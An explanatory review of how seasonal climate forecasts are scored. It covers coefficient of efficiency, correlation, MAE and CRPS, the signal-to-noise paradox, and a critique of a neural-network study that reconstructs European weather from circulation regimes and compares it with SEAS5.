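A new system can beat the raw ensemble mean without containing more information, because training on squared error also gives its forecast anomalies roughly the right size, while those of the raw mean have not been adjusted. With ten members and $S=0.25$, the mean still carries some noise and varies slightly too much. Shrinking its anomalies by 23% would raise its CE from 0.175 to 0.19. A network with a CE of 0.18 would beat the raw mean but not the corrected one. A fairer benchmark is the ensemble mean after the correction that its own centre would apply. Comparing correlations also avoids the problem.

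The established system may be worse than climatology. If its CE is −0.10 in some region, its MSE is 1.10 times climatology's, and a model that always predicts climatology has a skill score of 1 − 1/1.10, or +0.09, against it. Palma and colleagues therefore count a gain only where their model beats both SEAS5 and climatology, since a model that beats SEAS5 alone may do so only because its forecasts are closer to the long-term average. Their model met both conditions for temperature in parts of the United States, north-west Africa and the Arctic.

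### What the ensemble mean leaves out

Mason notes that centres often present the ensemble mean as their best guess. However, it does not resemble any season that could occur. With a signal share of 0.25, its anomalies are half the size of the real ones, and a map of it shows broad, faint patches where a real winter has sharp contrasts. If the jet stream over Europe were to settle either well to the north, bringing a mild winter, or well to the south, bringing a cold one, the mean could show a normal winter that no member had predicted.

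The mean also discards the spread among the members. Comer and colleagues found that GloSea's members were more widely scattered in winters when the ensemble-mean NAO was more negative, with a correlation of −0.73 between mean and spread. Part of this relationship arises because the pressure pattern shifts away from the fixed point near the Azores used to define the index. The rest suggests that winters with a negative NAO, which tend to be cold in northern Europe, are harder to predict.

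Probability scores judge the whole ensemble. The most common one for continuous quantities is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, writes for members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$ as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

The CRPS is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. Subtracting the second term gives an ensemble credit for representing uncertainty through its spread. Lower scores are better. With a single member, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it extends the MAE to ensembles and has the same units.

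Suppose four ensemble members forecast temperatures 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5°C above normal, giving a mean of 0.75°C. If the season turns out 2.0°C above normal, the members miss by 1.25°C on average. Subtracting half the average distance between them, 0.31°C, gives a CRPS of 0.94°C. Four members that all predicted 0.75°C would score 1.25°C. If the season turned out exactly 0.75°C above normal, the identical members would have a perfect score of 0 and the scattered ones would score 0.19°C. Any score of the ensemble mean would be the same for both ensembles in either case, because their means are equal.

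The ranked probability score (RPS) is the equivalent score for categories. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and observed cumulative probabilities. Suppose a forecast gives 20% to a dry season, 30% to a normal one and 50% to a wet one. The cumulative probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5 (the third is always 1). If the season is wet, the observed values are 0 and 0, and the score is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Equal chances for the three categories would have scored 0.56, so the skill score for that season is +0.48. If the season is dry, the forecast scores 0.89 and the skill score is −0.60.

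Both scores depend on the number of members. For a perfect ensemble with normal noise, the CRPS skill score against climatology is

$$1-\sqrt N\left(1+\frac1M\right).$$

At $S=0.25$ the CRPS skill score is −0.73 for one member, +0.05 for ten and +0.13 for infinitely many. An ensemble needs seven members to beat climatology, compared with four for CE, because a small ensemble also describes the range of outcomes poorly. The "fair" CRPS divides the second sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$, which makes its expected value the same for any number of members above one. Leutbecher suggests in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that users of weather forecasts could benefit from more than the 50 members that ECMWF runs, while scientists testing model changes could work with fewer than ten if they use fair scores.

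The +0.13 equals $1-\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CE}}$, the root mean square skill score of the WMO standard. If the noise is normal and equally large every year, the ensemble mean and a fixed spread describe the whole distribution, so scoring only the mean loses no information. This is the best argument for WMO's choice of a squared-error score for the mean. The argument fails when the spread varies predictably, as it may for the NAO, or when the members are badly overconfident, which cannot be detected by scoring the mean.

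Recent studies often report both a score for a single forecast or ensemble mean and a score for the whole ensemble. ECMWF's charts for forecasts a few weeks ahead show a squared-error skill score for the mean and a fair CRPS skill score for the ensemble. Dong and Mengaldo report correlations for their single forecast and a fair ranked probability skill score for 50 generated members. Bonev and colleagues report the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean, and also check that the spread matches the error. They note that a good CRPS at every grid point does not guarantee realistic weather maps, because each point is scored separately, so they also trained their model to reproduce how the atmosphere varies at different spatial scales.

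### The signal-to-noise paradox

In a perfect ensemble, the mean predicts the real season as well as it predicts one of the ensemble's members. In 2014, two groups around Adam Scaife and Rosie Eade at the Met Office found forecasts in which the mean predicts the real season better. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first cases came from the winter circulation over the North Atlantic, and that later studies found others in summer rainfall over northern Europe and in decadal forecasts. Taken at face value, these results mean the real world is more predictable than the model's world, so researchers call this a paradox.

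The ratio of predictable components (RPC) is the correlation of the ensemble mean with the observations divided by its correlation with individual members. For GloSea's NAO forecasts, Comer and colleagues estimate these correlations at 0.46 and 0.31 for a very large ensemble, which gives an RPC of 1.5. The model's signal has a standard deviation of 2.5 hPa and its noise 7.5 hPa. The signal would need a standard deviation of 3.9 hPa to match the correlation of 0.46. The ensemble mean therefore has the right sign about as often as one would hope, but its anomalies are about a third too small. The ensemble means of GenCast and SEAS5 are also too weak for the NAO.

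A signal that is too weak leaves the anomaly correlation unchanged. To see the effect on CE, let the amplitude ratio be $k$ times its best value, so that $a=kr$. Without a mean bias,

$$\mathrm{CE}=r^2\left[1-(1-k)^2\right].$$

| Size of forecast anomalies relative to the best size | ACC | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right size | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-thirds | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.19 |
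| A quarter | 0.50 | 0.11 |

CE penalises a weak signal far less than an exaggerated one. Halving anomalies of the right size loses a quarter of the potential skill, while doubling them loses all of it. If the correlation is positive, CE stays above zero however weak the anomalies are, because the forecasts only move closer to climatology. For GloSea, if the observed NAO varies as much as the model's, a very large ensemble would have a CE of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a signal of the right size, so a reader could not tell from the score that the signal was much too weak.

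On average, the observed NAO is about one and a half times as far from normal as GloSea's ensemble mean predicts. The forecast probabilities are also too cautious. When the ensemble mean is one of its own standard deviations above normal, the members imply a 63% chance of a positive NAO, but the chance consistent with the correlation of 0.46 is 70%.

Ensemble size also matters more when the signal is weak. With GloSea's values, J. M. Murphy's formula gives a correlation of 0.33 for the mean of ten members. A perfect ensemble with the same limit of 0.46 for infinitely many members would reach 0.39 with ten.

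### How paradoxical it is

Bröcker, Charlton–Perez and Weisheimer (2023), in *A statistical perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, argue that the result seems paradoxical only if one assumes that the members and the real season are interchangeable. They draw a triangle whose sides are the standard deviations of the ensemble mean, the observations and the error. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the mean and observation sides. If the mean and error sides meet at a right angle, which is the case $a=r$, no rescaling of the forecasts can reduce the error. Their version of the RPC uses the error of the mean in place of the spread, and it is above 1 when $a$ is smaller than $r$. The paradox is then the conditional bias in Murphy's decomposition of CE, with the forecast anomalies too small.

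The signal-to-noise paradox can remain even when the spread of the members matches the error of the mean, a common test of a good ensemble. With $r=0.46$ and $a=0.31$ as before, the mean squared error is 0.81. If the members also scatter around their mean with a variance of 0.81, the mean is on average as far from the members as from the observations, but its correlation is 0.33 with the members and 0.46 with the observations. The members have a total variance of only 0.91, compared with 1 for the observations, and the extra variance is in the part of the observations that is correlated with the ensemble mean. Matching spread and error therefore does not show that an ensemble is reliable. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* reaches the same view by another route, finding that the paradox always indicates unreliable forecasts.

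Bröcker and colleagues also conclude that we should expect the paradox in seasonal forecasts, because the correlation and the signal are both small and their ratio is sensitive to small changes in either. Some cases may therefore be accidents of short records. In GloSea's 23 winters, the 95% interval for the limiting correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.77. When Comer and colleagues resampled the winters, the model's signal was too strong instead of too weak in 21% of the samples.

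The longest tests also give mixed results. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, examined forecasts up to 46 days ahead. With 100 members and 80 starting dates in 2001–2020, the RPC for the winter NAO averaged over days 16 to 45 was about 1.5. For daily values, some of the high ratios clearly reflected sampling error, because they came with combinations of correlation, spread and variance that would be impossible in an unlimited sample. With a coarser version of the model, ten members and 3,120 starting dates in 1959–2023, the RPC for the daily NAO was about 1 at every lead time. Weisheimer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in seasonal hindcasts covering 110 years. Ratios exceeded 1 over parts of the North Atlantic late in the twentieth century but not in its early and middle decades, and a few winters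 with large anomalies dominated the result.

Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, extend the test to probability scores. They compare the skill a forecast would have if the outcomes came from its own ensemble with the skill it could reach against real outcomes after perfect recalibration. When they score only the ensemble mean by squared error, and the best correction is linear, the new test and the RPC classify the same forecasts as anomalous. With the CRPS and a score for yes-or-no events, they found equivocal evidence for the paradox in seasonal NAO hindcasts.

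The strongest evidence for a real fault comes from El Niño and La Niña. Comer and colleagues took the 11 winters with the largest Niño 3.4 anomalies and found a correlation of 0.72 for the ensemble mean. In over 99% of resamplings of these winters, the model's signal was too weak given its correlation. They chose the winters by the state of the Pacific rather than by forecast skill, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though 11 winters is a small sample. The 11 most neutral winters showed no skill.

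A model with a weak response to the tropics would produce this pattern. Weisheimer and colleagues report that seasonal models systematically underestimate the influence of the tropics on higher latitudes. They also list other possible causes, including the way storms reinforce large-scale wind patterns, the exchange of heat between ocean and air, and grids too coarse to represent either well. Specialists at a 2023 workshop in Oxford did not agree on an explanation and expected several faults to act together.

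Comer and colleagues could at least narrow down whether the model's signal or its noise needs correcting. Raising the signal to 3.9 hPa would give the simulated NAO a total standard deviation of 8.5 hPa, which is compatible with the observations. Cutting the noise to 4.9 hPa instead would reduce the total to 5.5 hPa, far below the observed value. The model's response to the predictable influences is therefore too weak, and its noise is about right.

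Because the RPC is so unstable, Weisheimer and colleagues suggest also reporting the slope of the regression of the observations on the ensemble mean. This slope is the $r/a$ of Murphy's decomposition, and a value above 1 means that the forecast anomalies are too small. A centre could multiply its anomalies by the slope, which is about 1.5 for GloSea's NAO forecasts. But given the interval quoted above for the correlation, the right factor could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5, so 23 winters are too few to show whether the anomalies should be amplified or damped further.

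## A test on European winters and summers, scored three ways

Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *AI reconstruction of European weather from the Euro-Atlantic regimes*, report ACC, CE and MAE for the same maps of European temperature and rainfall, so we can see where the three scores disagree on real data, and often why. They released the study in June 2025 and revised it that December. The journal version (2026) has the same conclusions in its abstract.

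### A small network and seven weather regimes

Much of Europe's weather depends on a few recurring circulation patterns over the North Atlantic and Europe, called weather regimes. Camilletti and colleagues derived seven of them from daily ERA5 maps of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. Low pressure dominates in three of the regimes, and in the other four a stationary high blocks the usual westerly winds. An index for each regime measures how closely a day's map resembles that regime's typical pattern.

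Camilletti and colleagues' neural network takes the monthly averages of the seven indices, the month and the year, and produces a map of temperature or rainfall anomalies for that month. It has only about 30,000 adjustable parameters, because the training period, 1940–2010, provides 852 months. Training minimised the mean squared error. They kept the warming trend in the temperature data so that the network could learn it, and scored the results over land for 2011–2024.

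In the main test the indices come from ERA5, so the network receives the observed circulation of the month whose weather it estimates. The test measures how much of a month's weather follows from the regimes. Camilletti and colleagues call the result a reconstruction rather than a forecast, because nobody knows January's circulation in November. They also trained versions with four regime indices, with only the index of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), and with no index. The last version has the date and the geography of Europe but no information about the circulation.

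The table gives the median of each score over the map. The last column, added here, is the squared correlation minus CE. At a single place, this difference would equal the sum of the two penalties in Murphy's decomposition, for conditional bias and for mean bias.

| Quantity | Indices | MAE | ACC | CE | ACC² − CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature | Seven | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
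| | Four | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| | NAO | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| | None | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Summer temperature | Seven | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| | Four | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| | NAO | 0.49 | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| | None | 0.54 | 0.32 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Winter rainfall | Seven | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| | Four | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| | NAO | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
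| | None | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Summer rainfall | Seven | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| | Four | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | NAO | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| | None | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The decomposition need not hold for medians over a map. If three places have squared correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the middle one has a penalty, of 0.3, their CEs are 0.1, 0.0 and 0.5. The median squared correlation (0.3) minus the median penalty (0) is 0.3, but the median CE is 0.1. The last column is therefore a rough guide.

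Camilletti and colleagues divided the anomalies by a typical size of daily variations at that time of year, averaged over the whole region, so the MAE is not in degrees either. If that size were 4°C in winter, an MAE of 0.29 would mean a typical miss of about 1.2°C. The scaling makes training easier, but it removes the MAE's main attraction, which is that it gives errors in degrees. The scaling also explains how summer can have the larger MAE although European winters are more variable.

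### Where the scores agree

MAE and CE show similar improvements. With seven indices instead of none, the MAE for winter temperature falls from 0.36 to 0.29, or 19%. CE rises from −0.06 to 0.29, which implies an 18% fall in root-mean-square error.

We can check this for every row. If the errors are roughly normal, dividing the MAE by $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CE}}$ gives the MAE of climatology, which the table lacks. The four rows for winter temperature give values between 0.34 and 0.37, and those for summer temperature between 0.47 and 0.50. The rainfall rows are about as consistent, as the theory for normal errors predicts. With seven indices, the typical error in winter temperature is about a sixth smaller than climatology's.

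Camilletti and colleagues report that going from four indices to seven raised CE for winter temperature by about 260%. Percentage changes in CE are misleading because climatology scores zero, so even a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 would be 300%. Nash and Sutcliffe proposed a better measure for an added component, the fraction of the remaining squared error that it removes. For winter temperature, the three extra indices removed 23% of that error (0.21/0.92). For winter rainfall, the reported rise of 41% corresponds to 8%.

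### A correlation from the calendar

Without indices, the network still has a correlation of 0.30 for winter temperature and 0.32 for summer temperature. For a given place and month, its output changes only with the year, so it is effectively a warming curve continued beyond 2010. Camilletti and colleagues also attribute these correlations to the long-term trend and note that they are not significant over large regions. For rainfall, which has a much weaker trend, the correlations are 0.05 in winter and 0.00 in summer.

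CE is negative for the same temperature estimates. Camilletti and colleagues take this to mean that the network cannot reproduce the size of the fluctuations, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because anomalies that are too small leave CE above zero when the correlation is positive. Without a mean bias, a summer CE of −0.17 would require the network's anomalies to have a standard deviation 0.84 times the observed one, which is implausibly large for a smooth curve.

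A mean bias is more likely. If we treat the summer medians as the scores of a single place, and the amplitude ratio is below 0.64, the bias must be between 0.41 and 0.52 observed standard deviations. In winter it would be between 0.24 and 0.39. The study reports neither the bias nor the amplitude ratio, so this is an inference. A bias fits the data well, though, because a network trained only up to 2010 could easily misjudge how warm the following years would be, and the gap in the last column is much larger for temperature than for rainfall.

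This error looks worse because it is compared with the 2011–2024 average, which already includes the recent warming. If the summers of 2011–2024 were 0.8 standard deviations warmer than the 1981–2010 normal, a CE of −0.17 would correspond to a reduction of error (RE) of +0.29. The warming curve could therefore have been useful compared with the normal available at the time.

### Four indices or seven in summer

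For summer temperature, increasing the number of indices from four to seven leaves MAE at 0.46 but raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. Potential skill rises from 0.16 to 0.23, but the penalties also grow, from about 0.13 to 0.18, so CE rises only from 0.03 to 0.05. The extra indices seem to help the network rank the summers by temperature without bringing its estimates much closer to the observed values.

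MAE would be poorly suited to detecting the gain in any case. Even if the penalties were zero in both versions, the higher correlation would reduce the typical error by only 4%, from 0.46 to 0.44. When Camilletti and colleagues trained the network repeatedly from different random starting points, the median MAE for seven indices varied by about as much, ±0.02 between runs. The correlations varied by ±0.04 in both versions, so their ranges just touch at 0.44, and the improvement in correlation is plausible but not certain.

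### Driven by SEAS5's own forecasts

A forecast has to use predicted indices. Camilletti and colleagues calculated the seven indices for each of 25 members of the SEAS5 forecasts issued on 1 November for the winter and on 1 May for the summer. They ran the network once for each member and averaged the 25 maps. They compared the result with the ensemble mean of SEAS5's own temperature and rainfall forecasts, after correcting each member by quantile mapping with the years 1981–2010. These years all precede the test, so the correction is fair in the sense of Risbey and colleagues.

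The network had a lower MAE than SEAS5, particularly for winter temperature and summer rainfall. Where the difference in MAE was large, the network also had a higher CE. Its correlation was slightly higher for temperature and about the same for rainfall. But CE was often close to zero or negative for both systems. Under Palma and colleagues' rule, a new system adds value only if it beats both SEAS5 and climatology, so much of the network's advantage does not count as added value.

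Camilletti and colleagues attribute the network's lower MAE to squared-error training, which damps its output, whereas SEAS5's forecasts vary more. Damping alone could produce such a gap, and quantile mapping would not remove it. If both systems had a correlation of 0.2, but the amplitude ratio was 0.5 for SEAS5 and 0.2 for the network, the network's MAE would be 4% lower and its CE would be +0.04, compared with −0.05 for SEAS5.

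A fairer comparison would use SEAS5 after a regression fitted to 1981–2010, which would damp its forecasts as well. The network with no indices would be another useful control. Its correlation for temperature comes entirely from the calendar, so comparing it with the SEAS5-driven version would show whether SEAS5's circulation forecasts contributed anything. *AI reconstruction of European temperature and precipitation anomalies from Euro-Atlantic weather regimes* (2026), the group's abstract for a September 2026 conference, accurately reports that the network matches or exceeds the SEAS5 ensemble mean on most single-value measures, but the size of the anomalies may account for most of that result.

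### How good the indices would have to be

Camilletti and colleagues also asked how accurate the indices must be for the network to beat SEAS5. They multiplied each observed index by $1+f$, where $f$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and repeated this 50 times for each size of error. The network's median correlation stayed above SEAS5's at every error size. Its CE fell below SEAS5's when the average relative error in the indices reached about 80% for winter rainfall and 120% for summer temperature. They take 80% as the largest average error that index forecasts can have.

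Indices disturbed by an error of 80% still have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true indices, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5's forecasts of the winter NAO in the GenCast study. The disturbed indices also differ from real forecasts in two ways. They vary about 1.4 times as much as the true ones, whereas an ensemble mean varies less. And because the error is proportional to the index, a regime that is absent in a given month always gets an index near zero, which no forecaster could guarantee. The threshold of 80% is therefore of little use for judging actual index forecasts.

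### Fourteen years, eight of them used in training

The test covers 14 years. The study describes the scored values as monthly means in some passages and seasonal means in others, which affects the uncertainty. At a single location, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.86 if it comes from 14 seasonal values, and of 0.38 to 0.77 if it comes from 42 independent monthly values.

Camilletti and colleagues also used eight of the 14 test years, 2011–2018, as validation data. They stopped the training when the error in those years was smallest, so those years influenced the network. They recalculated the scores for 2019–2024 alone and concluded that the effect was negligible. It was small for winter temperature, where CE fell from 0.29 to 0.27. But for summer temperature, CE fell from 0.05 to −0.11, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.44 and the MAE rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

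Camilletti and colleagues attribute the fall in CE to the shorter period and to CE's lack of a lower limit. The shorter period explains part of it, because the average of only six summers is a harder reference to beat. For seasonal means, this alone would lower a CE of 0.05 to about −0.06. The rest of the fall could be luck, or the network's forecasts could have lagged further behind the warming. The independent years give no evidence that seven observed indices predict summer temperature better than climatology over most of Europe.

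### What other recent evaluations measured

Other recent studies look at different variables and lead times. *SimCast-S2S* (Dang and Mamalakis, 2026) tests a generative model of rainfall three and four weeks ahead. *BG4Sea* (Martinez Balbontin, Charantonis and colleagues, 2026) covers nutrients, plankton and carbon in the ocean up to six months ahead.

| Study | Scores for a single value | Benchmarks | Scores for the ensemble |
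|---|---|---|---|
| Camilletti and colleagues | ACC, CE, MAE | SEAS5, average of the test years | None |
| Palma and colleagues | Rank correlation, RMSE skill score | SEAS5, climatology of 1981–2000 | CRPS skill score |
| Dang and Mamalakis | MAE, ACC | ECMWF ensemble mean, simpler neural networks | RPS and CRPS skill scores |
| Martinez Balbontin and colleagues | ACC, R², RMSE | Climatology, persistence | None |

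Palma and colleagues removed the warming trend from their temperature data with a smooth curve fitted only to earlier years. Their correlations therefore exclude the kind of skill that Camilletti's network got from the calendar, and they found that the trend dominates the skill of temperature forecasts. The measure they call ACC is Spearman's rank correlation. They write that the RMSE can be expressed in terms of it and the two biases, but Murphy's decomposition needs Pearson's coefficient, so readers cannot work out the biases from the published scores. They also scored the ensemble median by squared error, which favours the mean, so their scores may understate the model's skill for skewed rainfall. The colours on their skill maps run from 0 to 0.5, so readers cannot tell where the model is slightly worse than SEAS5 and where it is far worse.

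The MAE hardly separated the systems in Dang and Mamalakis's test. The mean of their 100 members had an MAE of 1.30 and ECMWF's had 1.32, in hundredths of a standard deviation, while the error varied by ±0.06 from one forecast to another. Three settings of the model, which differ in how much randomness they add to each member, all had an MAE of 1.30, although their correlations differed clearly. The table of errors has no row for climatology, which would have an MAE of about 0.8 standard deviations for normally distributed values. An error of 0.013 standard deviations would be nearly perfect, so the stated unit is hard to believe and only the comparison between systems is usable. Dang and Mamalakis chose the setting with the highest correlation in 2021–2025, their test years, so the correlation they report is probably a little too high.

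Martinez Balbontin and colleagues rely mainly on ACC, and one of their tables shows why. Before forecasting, they tested how well their network could compress and restore the state of the ocean. For silicate, the restored values explained 96% of the variance in the raw concentrations but only 26% of the variance in the anomalies. Most of the raw variance comes from permanent differences between regions and seasons. Their benchmarks, climatology and persistence, are weaker because neither is an established forecasting system, and they note that global seasonal forecasts of this kind are scarce. To compare versions of the model, they supplied the observed surface conditions for the month being forecast, and they present the resulting scores as an upper limit on skill. As with the observed regime indices, these scores do not show what a forecaster could have achieved.

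Correlation is still often reported alone. NOAA's *Seasonal Forecast System (SFS) Beta Near-Real-Time Capability Launched* introduces a new American system with maps of ACC for summer sea-surface temperature, forecast from 1 March in 1991–2020, beside maps for its predecessor and SEAS5. ACC cannot show whether the new system's forecasts are too warm or its anomalies too large, but NOAA has published the hindcasts, so anyone can calculate the other scores.

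Dong and Mengaldo removed more of the correctable errors. They scored their probabilities in five categories, with boundaries taken from each system's own past forecasts, and removed a linear trend from temperature. A constant bias affects neither this score nor their correlation, so the comparison is a fair test of the information in the forecasts but a poor guide to how accurate the raw forecasts are.

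The choice of comparison forecast matters as much as the choice of score. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found that a physical model outperformed machine-learned models mainly because of its ensemble mean. But the paper's maps for the more recent 2.5-year period compare the machine-learned models with a single ensemble member, which is much easier to beat.

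SEAS6 will soon replace SEAS5 as the system to beat. According to Stockdale, it will start real-time production in the last quarter of 2026, with ensembles of 101 members. Where the signal share is 0.09, going from 25 members to 101 could by itself raise CE from 0.05 to 0.08, so a network that only just beats SEAS5 today could score below SEAS6.
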